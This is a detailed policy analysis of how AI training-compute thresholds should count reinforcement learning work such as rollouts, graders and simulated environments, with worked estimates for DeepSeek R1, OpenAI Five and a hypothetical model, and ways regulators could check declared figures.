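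Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters is being trained in customer service, and a language model with 100 billion plays the customer. If each writes 500 tokens in a turn, the model being trained uses about 10^13 FLOP and the customer model about 10^14. A count that leaves out the customer model would miss most of the compute used to write the conversation, even though this is an ordinary training setup and the developer isn't trying to avoid a threshold.

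A developer could also lower its compute count by labeling part of the training process as environment. A large teacher model that assesses the main model's attempts word by word would normally count under the study's rule. The developer could instead place the same teacher inside the environment as a "tutor" that comments on each draft, or offer the model a search like AlphaGo Zero's as a tool. The calculations and their effect on learning would hardly change, but a rule that excludes environments would no longer count them.

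In Hilton and colleagues' formula, the developer pays for N + N_e, so it normally has a reason to keep both small. A threshold that counts only N gives it a reason to prefer a smaller model and a more elaborate environment when its total is close to the limit. The reduction in counted compute has to be worth the extra engineering and any loss in quality, and there is no public evidence that a developer has done this. But Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute can encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

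On these arguments, the best rule is to count the forward passes of any neural network that responds to the model during training, whether the developer calls it a user, a tool, a tutor or a world model. Compilers, browsers and game engines would not count. A game opponent that is a copy of the model would count, but the developer shouldn't count its passes again if the rollout total already includes them.

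This rule would need an exception for services that the developer neither runs nor orders for training, such as a public search engine that happens to use a neural network. The exception shouldn't cover a simulated customer rented from another company, because developers could then avoid counting this compute by outsourcing it.

Physics simulators remain the hardest case. The Commission's general rule seems to include them, while a rule limited to neural networks would leave them out. Leaving them out is probably better for a threshold meant to track capability, because a developer can make a simulation use much more compute without teaching the model anything more. Some simulators now use neural networks for some tasks, such as rendering realistic camera images, and the compute for those tasks would count even under the narrower rule.

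## Can environment compute be declared separately and checked?

A rule that counts a simulated customer but not a compiler only works if developers can record the compute for each separately. They usually can, because in a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a language model processes a known number of tokens and a sandbox occupies a processor core for a known time. How much work the separation takes depends on how the developer arranges the machines. Outsiders will find it much harder to confirm the figures, especially those for the model's own attempts.

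### Two ways to arrange the machines

Some developers use the same chips to generate rollouts and then to learn from them, as DeepSeek did with R1, according to its 2025 account of the training. The chips generate a batch of rollouts, run a grading model and a reference copy of the main model over them, and then update the main model. Between phases, the software moves models it no longer needs out of the chips' memory. Other programs check the answers, which is slow, so DeepSeek runs these checks at the same time as the other phases.

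Other developers generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, on separate groups of chips. The US company Prime Intellect used an extreme form of this in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own machines and sent them to a central cluster, which updated the model and sent back new weights. The cluster didn't wait for the slowest contributors, so some rollouts came from slightly older versions of the model.

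In both layouts, the environment usually runs elsewhere, on ordinary processors or on another company's servers.

A developer can total the compute for each group of chips separately without extra work, because it already knows how many chips each group had and for how long. When the same chips alternate between tasks, the developer also needs the start and end time of each phase. The European Commission's rule for adding up periods with different numbers of chips works just as well for periods with different tasks.

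| Layout | What separates the parts | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and learning on separate chips | Chip-hours of each group | Rollouts and graders, if they share a group |
| Generation and learning in turns on the same chips | Start and end times of each phase | Phases that overlap |
| Environment on ordinary processors | Core-hours | Nothing, but core-hours aren't operations |
| Environment rented from another company | The bill, often in tokens | The supplier's hardware and often the size of its model |
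| Physics simulator on the learner's own GPU | Nothing without special measurement | Simulation, rollouts and learning |

A developer with separate groups of chips should calculate the compute of each group separately. The Commission's formula uses one average peak speed and one average utilisation, which can give the wrong answer for RL. Suppose 1,000 new chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second do the learning at 40% utilisation, while 3,000 older chips with a peak of 3×10^14 generate text at 10%. Together they perform 4.9×10^17 FLOP per second, but the formula gives 3.3×10^17. The true figure is 47% above the estimate, outside the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow.

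### What token logs can separate

With the architecture-based method, a developer can calculate a separate compute figure for every neural network in the run, whatever the layout. Erben and colleagues see this as the method's main strength, because it can link each operation to the technique that used it.

The developer has to log every token the model processes, though, including those it rereads. Suppose a coding model takes 20 turns, reading 500 tokens of test output and writing 500 of its own in each. The finished transcript has 20,000 tokens. If the server keeps its intermediate results while the tests run, the model processes each token once. If the server discards them, the model has to reread the whole conversation in every turn and processes 210,000 tokens. For a model with 10 billion active parameters, this raises the compute for the attempt from 4×10^14 to 4.2×10^15 FLOP.

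The Commission's exemption for repeated calculations probably lets an EU provider declare the lower figure, but California's law has no such exemption. Chip-hours include the repeated work either way, which is one reason two honest estimates of the same run can differ.

Token logs don't help with compilers, browsers or physics simulators.

### What chip-hours can separate

Erben and colleagues consider the hardware-based formula's broad coverage an advantage unless a law treats some techniques differently from others. They think the total can't then be split by technique, because it doesn't show what particular operations were used for. They add that current tools can't measure a GPU's utilisation for more than one process. A developer that has to report one technique separately would need to run it on separate hardware, which might slow the run because the machines would have to exchange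 more data.

This is less of an obstacle in RL than it sounds. Developers that generate and learn on separate chips have already made that split for their own reasons, and where the same chips alternate between the two, developers can separate the phases by when they ran. The problem remains when one chip does both at the same time.

Different number formats add to the problem. A chip might train one model in a 16-bit format while running another in an 8-bit format, which has roughly twice the peak speed. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smaller format for the whole estimate. They accept that this may overstate the total, but think such cases are rare in frontier training. Because this method could double the estimate for the 16-bit work, a developer near a threshold would have good reason to run the two jobs separately.

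Environment compute is hardest to declare separately when a physics simulator runs on the same GPU as the learner. In a system such as Isaac Gym, the GPU advances thousands of simulated robots by one step, runs the model to choose their next movements, and updates the model after a number of steps. Each of these jobs can take a fraction of a second, and all of them may run in one process, so there are no separate chip-hours to report for the simulator.

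The developer can still estimate the simulator's share from samples. Profiling tools record how long each small program on a chip runs, and some also count its floating-point operations. They slow the chip down too much to leave on for months, but a developer could profile a few minutes at several points in the run and multiply the average per simulation step by the number of steps. Several samples are needed because the simulator's workload changes with the contacts it simulates, and a robot that has learned to walk touches the ground differently from one that keeps falling over. The estimate could easily be off by tens of per cent, but even a rough figure would show whether simulation makes up 5% or 50% of the total.

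### The utilisation error

A chip processes many tokens at once when a model learns from text it has generated, but the model generates each attempt one token at a time. During generation, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Developers reduce this idle time by generating many attempts together, but a few long attempts often keep running after the rest have finished.

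Suppose 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days. At their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, they would perform 2.6×10^25 FLOP. If they spend the whole time generating text at 10% utilisation, they perform only 2.6×10^24 FLOP. A developer that declares 40% utilisation, a normal value for pre-training, would report 1.03×10^25 FLOP, which is four times the true figure and enough by itself to put the run above the EU threshold.

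In a real run the chips would also do some learning. If generation takes 70% of the time at 10% utilisation and learning takes 30% at 40%, the average is 19%, and the run uses about 4.9×10^24 FLOP. Declaring 40% throughout would still give more than twice that total. A developer could also understate the total by measuring utilisation during generation and applying the result to the learner.

The word "utilisation" is ambiguous too. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time a chip was running any program. A chip generating text can score close to 100% on that measure while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it is capable of. The Commission's annex uses the phrase "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without a warning about this ambiguity, although the formula only makes sense if utilisation means the share of peak speed.

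A developer can avoid these errors by calculating utilisation from the model's size and the tokens processed per second. But the hardware-based estimate is then no longer independent, because chip-hours and peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based formula. If the token log omits discarded rollouts, both estimates will omit them and still agree.

### How OpenAI Five and AlphaZero separated the parts

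By 2018 OpenAI was already using separate machines to run Dota 2, choose the model's moves and update the model. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* estimates compute only for the updating, or "optimization", at 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days on up to 1,536 GPUs.

Because that group did a separate job, an outsider can roughly check the figure. The network had about 159 million parameters, and five copies of it played on each team. The learner processed batches of about 2 million game steps every 2 seconds. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each copy and step, it used about 4.8×10^15 FLOP per second. Over OpenAI Five's 180 days of training, that adds up to about 860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 11% more than OpenAI's figure. This is close, given that the inputs are round numbers and OpenAI changed the model and the batch size during training. The check isn't fully independent, since OpenAI may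 have used similar inputs.

If the learner used each step about once, the same approach puts the compute for choosing moves at about 260 petaFLOP/s-days, a third of the compute for learning from them. The GPUs that chose the moves cost about as much as those that did the learning, so if both groups used the same type of chip, the first achieved only about a third of the second's utilisation. Applying the learner's utilisation to both groups would then have overstated the compute for choosing moves about threefold.

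The game ran on ordinary processors at about half its normal speed, because OpenAI found that this let it run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. OpenAI could have declared this part in core-hours without affecting the other two.

DeepMind used separate chips to play games and train the network for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. Its 2018 paper in *Science* reports 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for playing games and 16 second-generation TPUs for training, so the chip-hours for the two tasks were separate from the start. The chip counts don't give the ratio of operations, because the two generations have different speeds and could have had different utilisation. The first generation was also built for integer arithmetic, which only California's threshold clearly counts.

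### What EU providers have to declare

The notification to the Commission requires only a single total and a description of the method.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is more detailed. Companies that sign the voluntary code commit to documenting all the information listed in its *Model Documentation Form*, which has five fields related to compute.

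| Field | What the provider records for the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Training compute | One total, to two significant figures, and the method |
| Training time | Days elapsed and hardware-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure |
| Data | Number of training, testing and validation data points, such as tokens, and how the provider obtained them |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used for training, to two significant figures, if the provider can estimate them |
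| Inference compute | Operations for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens |

None of these fields reports RL, rollouts, graders or environments separately. The hardware-days come closest to doing so, because a provider that generates rollouts on older chips would list those chips on their own line. If it used one chip type for everything, the form would give only a combined figure. The provider also describes which period its training time covers, but unless that description is specific, a reader may not be able to tell whether the period includes the RL run.

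The form's inference field could help an official estimate the compute used for rollouts. The provider already has to document how much compute a token takes, so the form would only need to add the number of rollout tokens. For example, a model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4×10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. If the provider reported 20 trillion rollout tokens, the official could calculate that the rollouts took about 8×10^24 FLOP.

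Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after release, but they give the AI Office the information intended for it only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The European Commission lists notifications and incident reports among the documents that providers submit through its online platform, but not this documentation. National authorities can request even less detail, since their version of the compute figure gives only the order of magnitude.

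Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation measures unless the model has systemic risk. If such a provider leaves rollouts out of its compute count and its total comes to just below 10^25 FLOP, it could therefore also avoid having to keep the records that might reveal the omission. The AI Office could still ask for other information.

According to the form, its compute figures are a stopgap until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a type of secondary law, on how to measure and calculate them. That act could require separate lines for RL without any change to the AI Act.

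### What an itemised declaration could look like

Erben and colleagues want providers to keep records for each training phase, including the number and type of chips, their utilisation and the model's architecture. They also suggest that providers write a formula for each phase and link it to the supporting documents. This would separate RL compute from pre-training compute, but it would not break RL compute down into its parts.

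A fuller declaration would list each part on its own line. The table shows an example for a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters. Its grader is a language model with 50 billion, and the developer rents a simulated customer from a supplier that doesn't disclose its model's size.

| Part | Method | FLOP | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 FLOP per parameter, 11.7 trillion tokens | 7.0×10^24 | 10% |
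| Learner | 6 FLOP per parameter, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^24 | 10% |
| Rollouts, including discarded ones | 2 FLOP per parameter, 8 trillion tokens | 1.6×10^24 | 10% |
| Grader | 2 FLOP per parameter, 8 trillion tokens | 8×10^23 | 10% |
| Environment: simulated customer | 2 trillion tokens from the bill, assumed size of 200 billion parameters | 8×10^23 | 4×10^23 to 1.6×10^24 |
| Environment: code sandboxes | 20 million core-hours from the scheduler | Not converted | Core-hours measured directly |

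The developer can fill in such a table without deciding whether a simulated customer legally counts. A regulator can add up the lines that its rule includes, and redo the sum if the rule changes. Giving an uncertainty for each line is also more informative than giving one margin for the total. Here nearly all the uncertainty about the environment's compute comes from the size of one rented model, and the supplier could remove it by disclosing one figure.

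Reporting sandbox compute in core-hours, rather than converting it to operations, avoids false precision. Twenty million core-hours is only about 7×10^20 simple operations, which is too few to affect the training-compute total.

An itemised declaration would reveal more about a developer's methods than a single total would. For example, the ratio of rollout tokens to learner tokens shows how many attempts the developer discards, which competitors would like to know. Erben and colleagues note that developers may treat even architecture and data-set size as secret. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the AI Office receives, so developers have a reason to keep the itemised figures out of public reports but not to withhold them from the regulator.

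### Checking the figures

#### Two estimates of the same run

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. A regulator could compare the two and ask for an explanation if they are far apart. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

The hardware-day and compute fields in the *Model Documentation Form* allow a quick version of this check. The form's sample entries are 4×10^5 days on Nvidia A100 chips, 2×10^5 days on H100 chips and 2.4×10^25 FLOP. These entries only illustrate the format and needn't belong to one model. If a real provider submitted them for one model, they would imply a utilisation of about 86% at 16-bit speeds, far above the usual 20% to 60%. The AI Office should then ask why. Rounding weakens the check, since with hardware-days given to one significant figure,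 the implied utilisation could be anywhere from about 72% to 108%.

Comparing totals is a poor way to find missing rollouts. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for learning and 2×10^24 for rollouts. Leaving out the rollouts reduces the total from 1.1×10^25 to 9×10^24, a factor of about 1.2, while two honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The regulator would have a better chance if the developer reported rollouts separately, because it could then compare the hours that chips spent generating them with the number of tokens reported.

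The study also proposes using the average of the two estimates as the official figure, but its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, since estimates of 1 and 1.4 have means of 1.18 and 1.17. But averaging assumes that both methods measure the same thing. If the developer in an earlier example discards nine in ten tokens, the true figure is 26 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, while the standard formula gives 6. The geometric mean is then 12.5 and the harmonic mean 9.8, both less than half the true figure. A second estimate is a useful check, but in RL the two shouldn't be averaged until the developer has explained why they differ.

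Energy use can serve as a third estimate, since a regulator can infer chip-hours from megawatt-hours. It has the same weakness as chip-hours, because a chip waiting for data from memory still draws a lot of power. All these figures come from the developer, so comparing them can't detect a developer that falsifies its reports consistently, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Cloud records and the problem of rollouts

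Cloud companies can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. For billing and maintenance, they already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much data moved between those chips. Erben and colleagues consider using these records technically feasible but legally difficult. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company to confirm their figures. This check is less reliable when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

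Pre-training is relatively easy to recognise in these records because few other jobs look like it. Tens of thousands of chips work on one model for months and constantly exchange data over a very fast network.

Generating rollouts looks much more like serving a model to customers. In both cases, a small group of chips runs a copy of the model to answer prompts, often with the same software. The groups don't need to exchange much data, so the work can be spread over many sites. The main difference is how the answers are used afterwards, which doesn't involve the chips that generated them. A developer may also run both jobs on the same machines, for instance by generating rollouts when customer demand is low. The cloud company's record then shows the total hours but not how many went to each job.

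The traffic differs somewhat because rollout machines need fresh weights from the learner throughout the run, while a model that serves customers changes much less often. OpenAI Five's learner published a new version every 32 updates, or about once a minute at 2 seconds per batch, and the GPUs that chose the moves frequently checked for new versions. Regular weight transfers would be a reason to suspect RL, but they wouldn't show how many tokens the machines generated or how many the developer discarded.

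Sandboxes are harder still to identify from outside, because a program that compiles code for an RL run looks like any other program that compiles code. They are fairly easy to check if the developer cooperates. An auditor could rerun a random sample of recorded tasks, measure the core-hours, and compare the result with the declared total.

INTELLECT-2 shows that technical checks on rollouts are possible too. Prime Intellect couldn't assume its contributors were honest, so it had them send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each rollout. Prime Intellect could then check the fingerprint by processing the finished text again, which is faster than generating it, and confirm that the contributor had used the right model. An auditor could use a similar method to confirm that logged rollouts came from the model the developer named, but this wouldn't reveal rollouts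 the developer had left out of the log.

Erben and colleagues also mention chips that securely record their own activity, which would cover all kinds of computation. The technology isn't ready, and it would require cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

#### Benchmark results and whistleblowers

Regulators could also look for models that perform much better than expected from their declared compute. This requires no confidential data, and Erben and colleagues recommend it as a trigger for further questions. But the underlying statistics concern pre-training, and later training can improve a model's scores with very little compute. In one experiment they cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. A regulator that relied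 on the score alone might suspect a large undeclared run. In RL, a surprisingly good result could come from hidden rollouts, better tasks or a better algorithm, and a regulator can't tell which from the score.

Employees are better placed to notice that a declaration leaves out rollouts or a simulated customer, because they can see both the logs and the figures the company submits. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. But an engineer can report a breach only if it is clear what the company should have counted. The Commission's guidelines are clear enough about discarded rollouts but not about simulated customers or physics simulators, so a company that left out either of those could say it had read the rules differently.

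## How much does the total change with the counting rule?

Counting a model's own attempts may add almost nothing to its training-compute total or more than double it, depending on how much of the training is reinforcement learning (RL) and how many attempts the developer discards. A hypothetical model shows each rule's effect on the total, and published training runs give some idea of how realistic the example is.

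### One model under each rule

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. During RL, the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them once. A second language model of the same size acts as the environment and also generates 10 trillion tokens. Some tasks also need code sandboxes, which occupy 100,000 processor cores for 30 days.

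| Part | Calculation | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.3×10^13 | 7.8×10^24 | 7.8×10^24 |
| Learner | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 6×10^23 | 8.4×10^24 |
| Rollouts that the learner trains on | 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 2×10^23 | 8.6×10^24 |
| Discarded rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × 9×10^12 | 1.8×10^24 | 1.04×10^25 |
| Environment: language model | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2×10^24 | 1.24×10^25 |
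| Environment: code sandboxes | 10^5 cores × 5×10^10 operations per second × 2.6×10^6 seconds | 1.3×10^22, mostly integer operations | 1.24×10^25 |

Counting the discarded rollouts puts the model over the EU's 10^25 threshold. Counting the sandboxes adds about 0.1%, even assuming a high speed per core. If the developer counted only the learner and the sandboxes, it would need to run more than 120 such processor farms for a month to reach the threshold.

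The rules in force or under discussion stop at different rows of that table:

| Rule | Total for this model |
|---|---|
| Learner only, as in a narrow reading of California's SB 53 | 8.4×10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues' tests, leaving out discarded attempts and the replies to them | 8.8×10^24 |
| European Commission's cumulative count, without the environment | 1.04×10^25 |
| European Commission's cumulative count, with the language model as environment | 1.24×10^25 |
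| Broad reading of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois | 1.24×10^25 |
| European Commission's formula, if the developer enters every forward pass of the main model at the full-pass rate | 1.44×10^25 |

This model stays below the 10^26 threshold in the United States and South Korea under every counting rule, since its highest total is about a seventh of that. But a model trained on ten times as many tokens at every stage would have a learner-only total of 8.4×10^25, which is below the American threshold, and a total with rollouts of 1.04×10^26, which is above it.

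The EU accepts a 30% margin of error. Leaving out rollouts omits 2×10^24 FLOP, which is 24% of the learner-only total of 8.4×10^24 FLOP and therefore within the margin. If the language model acting as the environment also counts, the omission rises to 48% of the learner-only total, which is outside the margin.

The environment figure is also an underestimate, because it covers only the text that the second model writes. Each model must also read what the other writes. Even if neither model processes a token twice, this reading adds 2×10^24 FLOP for each model and brings the total to 1.64×10^25. A grader of the same size that read all the main model's attempts would add another 2×10^24.

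Synthetic data for pre-training can change the total by a similar amount. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. At the same ratio, generating synthetic data for the hypothetical model would take another 2×10^24 FLOP, as much as all its rollouts. The Commission's rule would count this compute if the data wasn't public.

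### The ratio of rollout to learner compute

Let k be the number of tokens the model generates for each token the learner trains on. If the learner makes one pass over T tokens, the model has generated kT, so

rollout compute / learner compute = 2PkT / 6PT = k/3

The parameter count P cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on model size. If the learner uses every token once, k is 1 and rollouts use a third as much compute as learning. At k = 3, the two are equal. If the developer keeps one token in ten, k is 10 and rollouts use 3.3 times as much compute as learning.

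With k = 1, the hypothetical model's rollouts would add only 2×10^23 FLOP, for a total of 8.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The total would reach the threshold at k = 8.

The effect on the total also depends on how much of it is RL. The table shows how much a learner-only total rises when the developer also counts rollouts. "RL share" means learning and rollouts together as a share of all training compute.

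| RL share | Increase at k = 1 | Increase at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% | 63% |
| 80% | 25% | 160% |

#### What changes the ratio

The ratio of k/3 assumes that the learner makes one pass over each token. If it makes m passes over the same attempts, the ratio falls to k/(3m). Other features of a run, such as a reference model, raise the share of compute that a learner-only count misses. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which converts RL compute into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token and another 2 if a reference model reads it. With k = 1, adding the reference model doubles the compute outside the learner.

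The ratio also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that the model's attention mechanism saves memory but requires more arithmetic. For texts of about 4,000 tokens, generating a token takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 2, while the compute for learning hardly changes, so the ratio for R1 is closer to 2k/3.

The number of attempts per question is different from k, though the two are easy to confuse. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that developers have a model try each question from a few to hundreds of times. GRPO, the usual algorithm for this, trains the model on all of a question's attempts, because it compares each attempt's score with the group's average. So a developer can generate 16 attempts per question, train on all 16, and have a k of 1.

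However, GRPO also gives developers a reason to discard attempts. If all 16 attempts at a question get the same score, none is better than average and they contribute almost nothing to training. Skipping these groups saves learner compute and raises k. Questions that are much too easy or too hard for the model therefore increase the rollout share, which is one reason the share is hard to predict before a run.

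#### An experiment that measured the split

In small runs reported in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They separately logged the tokens used for generating attempts, updating the model and running a grader. They then varied how they divided a roughly fixed budget and looked for the runs with the highest reward.

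When a simple rule graded a 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of their compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, they used about 44%. Counting only the updates would therefore have missed about 28% of the RL compute in the first case and 56% in the second.

The standard formulas give similar figures. With k = 1, learning should take 75% of the compute without a grading model, and 47% if a 7-billion-parameter grader reads everything a 3-billion-parameter model writes. The match is partly luck, because the researchers used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and needs less compute per token. The results show that a grader more than twice the size of the model can account for more of the compute than the rollouts. They don't show what large developers do, because the researchers chose which update shares to test.

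### DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek is the most useful real case because it has published both the number of attempts and the chip-hours. Given these figures, a widely used estimate of its RL compute appears far too high.

In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone before it made R1, at 6.1×10^23 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts. That is about a fifth of the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP for pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate uses 8,000 training steps and 4,000 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek had not yet said how many attempts the model made per step, so Epoch AI borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, and warned that this was the biggest source of uncertainty.

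DeepSeek has since published the missing number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 32 questions per step with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts, and 10,400 steps. That makes 5.3 million attempts in total, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the model generated about 2.7×10^10 tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and each token takes about 4 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, so the RL took about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of pre-training. The average length is an assumption, but even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the same arithmetic would give only about 8×10^22 FLOP, or 2%. (DeepSeek's attention mechanism would add to this for such long texts.)

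The reported chip-hours also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is too high. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reports 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero. At their 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 3.6×10^23 FLOP in that time, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate. The actual total would be lower still, because chips never reach their peak speed in practice.

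The same correction applies to Erben and colleagues' figure of roughly 20% for R1's post-training, which matches Epoch AI's early estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still puts R1's total at 4×10^24 FLOP, roughly pre-training plus the old RL estimate. R1 is therefore weak evidence that RL already took a large share of compute in early 2025, but better evidence that a little RL compute can greatly improve a model. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL training.

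#### Hours and operations give different shares

R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many chip-hours as pre-training but only about 0.3% as many operations. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. If both percentages are right, the chips ran at about 3% of their peak speed during RL, compared with about 35% during pre-training.

Such low utilisation is plausible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. A regulator that knew only R1-Zero's chip-hours and assumed the same utilisation as in pre-training would estimate about 1.2×10^23 FLOP, roughly 12 times the token-count estimate.

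In the hypothetical model, rollouts make up 19% of the operations if the environment doesn't count. If pre-training and learning run at 25% utilisation and generation at 10%, rollouts take about 37% of the chip-hours.

#### What the counting rule does to R1

DeepSeek doesn't report separate hours for generation and learning, but its description of the training is detailed enough to work out k. The model generated 8,192 attempts at a time, and the learner went through them once, in 16 batches, so k was 1. Given that k, and because generation takes more compute with DeepSeek's attention mechanism, rollouts took about 40% of the RL compute. Leaving them out would still lower the model's total by only about 0.1%.

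Whether R1-Zero's training counts toward R1's total affects more of the hours. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on the whole project: 101,000 on R1-Zero, 41,000 on R1, and 5,000 on creating fine-tuning data. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero's weights, so under the Commission's rules R1-Zero's training probably doesn't belong in R1's total. Excluding it would remove more than two thirds of the reported hours. R1 did learn partly from text that R1-Zero had written, and generating that text counts if the text isn't public.

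### Other published runs

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that the RL for its 2025 model M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours. That is more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together. The hours convert to between 9×10^21 and 1.8×10^23 FLOP, depending on which of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges one uses. They also don't show how much time went to generating attempts.

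*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model from AllenAI. Pre-training used most of the chip-hours for its 32-billion-parameter version. The final post-training took about nine days and included RL and two kinds of fine-tuning. AllenAI ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and testing intermediate versions took a larger share of the compute in post-training than in pre-training. The Commission exempts discarded experiments and purely diagnostic tests, so post-training can use much more compute than legally counts.

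Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is at the other extreme. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing and technology agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that it spent more compute on RL than had gone into pre-training the base model. If so, RL made up more than half of the total, and with a k of 10 the full total would be more than 60% higher than a learner-only count. One disclosure about a specialised coding model can't support Digital Applied's broader conclusion that frontier labs in general now spend more compute on post-training than on pre-training.

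#### Experiments would change the total most

Counting the work that comes before a final training run would change the total more than counting rollouts would. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The estimates for the two Chinese companies use spending disclosed in their stock-market filings and cover slightly later periods.

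A rule that assigned all this spending to the released models would multiply their combined total by about four to ten. The increase would be smaller if measured in computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The spending also includes basic research that may help later models more than current ones. The Commission exempts failed experiments, but some of the spending went on synthetic data, which may count toward the total.

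### Epoch AI's estimates of RL's share

The public figures for the models most people consider frontier are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. In 2025, it estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, which it assumed was the base model. It added that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total.

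RL compute can't have kept growing tenfold for long if it started near 10% of pre-training compute, because one such increase would have made the two equal. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says RL was still a small fraction of training cost in the early days of both o1 and its successor o3. If RL compute grew tenfold between the two, its share for o1 must have been much closer to 1% than to 10%. The public data on RL scaling are thin, according to the newsletter.

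None of these estimates gives a share for a model released in 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that the labs are intensely focused on scaling up RL, which suggests a rising share but doesn't quantify it.

Experiments on small models suggest that RL's share of training compute should rise as the total budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because RL worked poorly until the model had learned enough in pre-training. The model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the upward trend is more useful than the exact percentages.

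RL's share of training compute may also become harder to define. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests a method that mixes ordinary training text into the RL updates. Its compute comparison includes generation, learning and the added text. Such a run has no clear boundary between RL and other training, though a developer can still count the generated tokens.

#### How Epoch AI treats rollouts

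Epoch AI has no published rule for rollouts. *Estimation*, which explains the method behind Epoch AI's database of models, uses the standard 6 FLOP per parameter per token and records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training figure. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says it adds pre-training and post-training compute together and leaves out "ancillary" uses such as generating synthetic data. Neither description makes clear where discarded rollouts belong.

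Epoch AI included generation in its R1-Zero estimate, but it counted 4 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass, with no separate forward pass for the learner. For a model with ordinary attention, the same approach would give 2 plus 4, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This equals the learner-only figure when k is 1, so an estimate that appears to include rollouts can match one that leaves them out.

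### What leading developers do not disclose

In 2025 Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of a leading reasoning model to have shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of performance against RL compute over a roughly hundredfold range, but its compute axis had no numbers.

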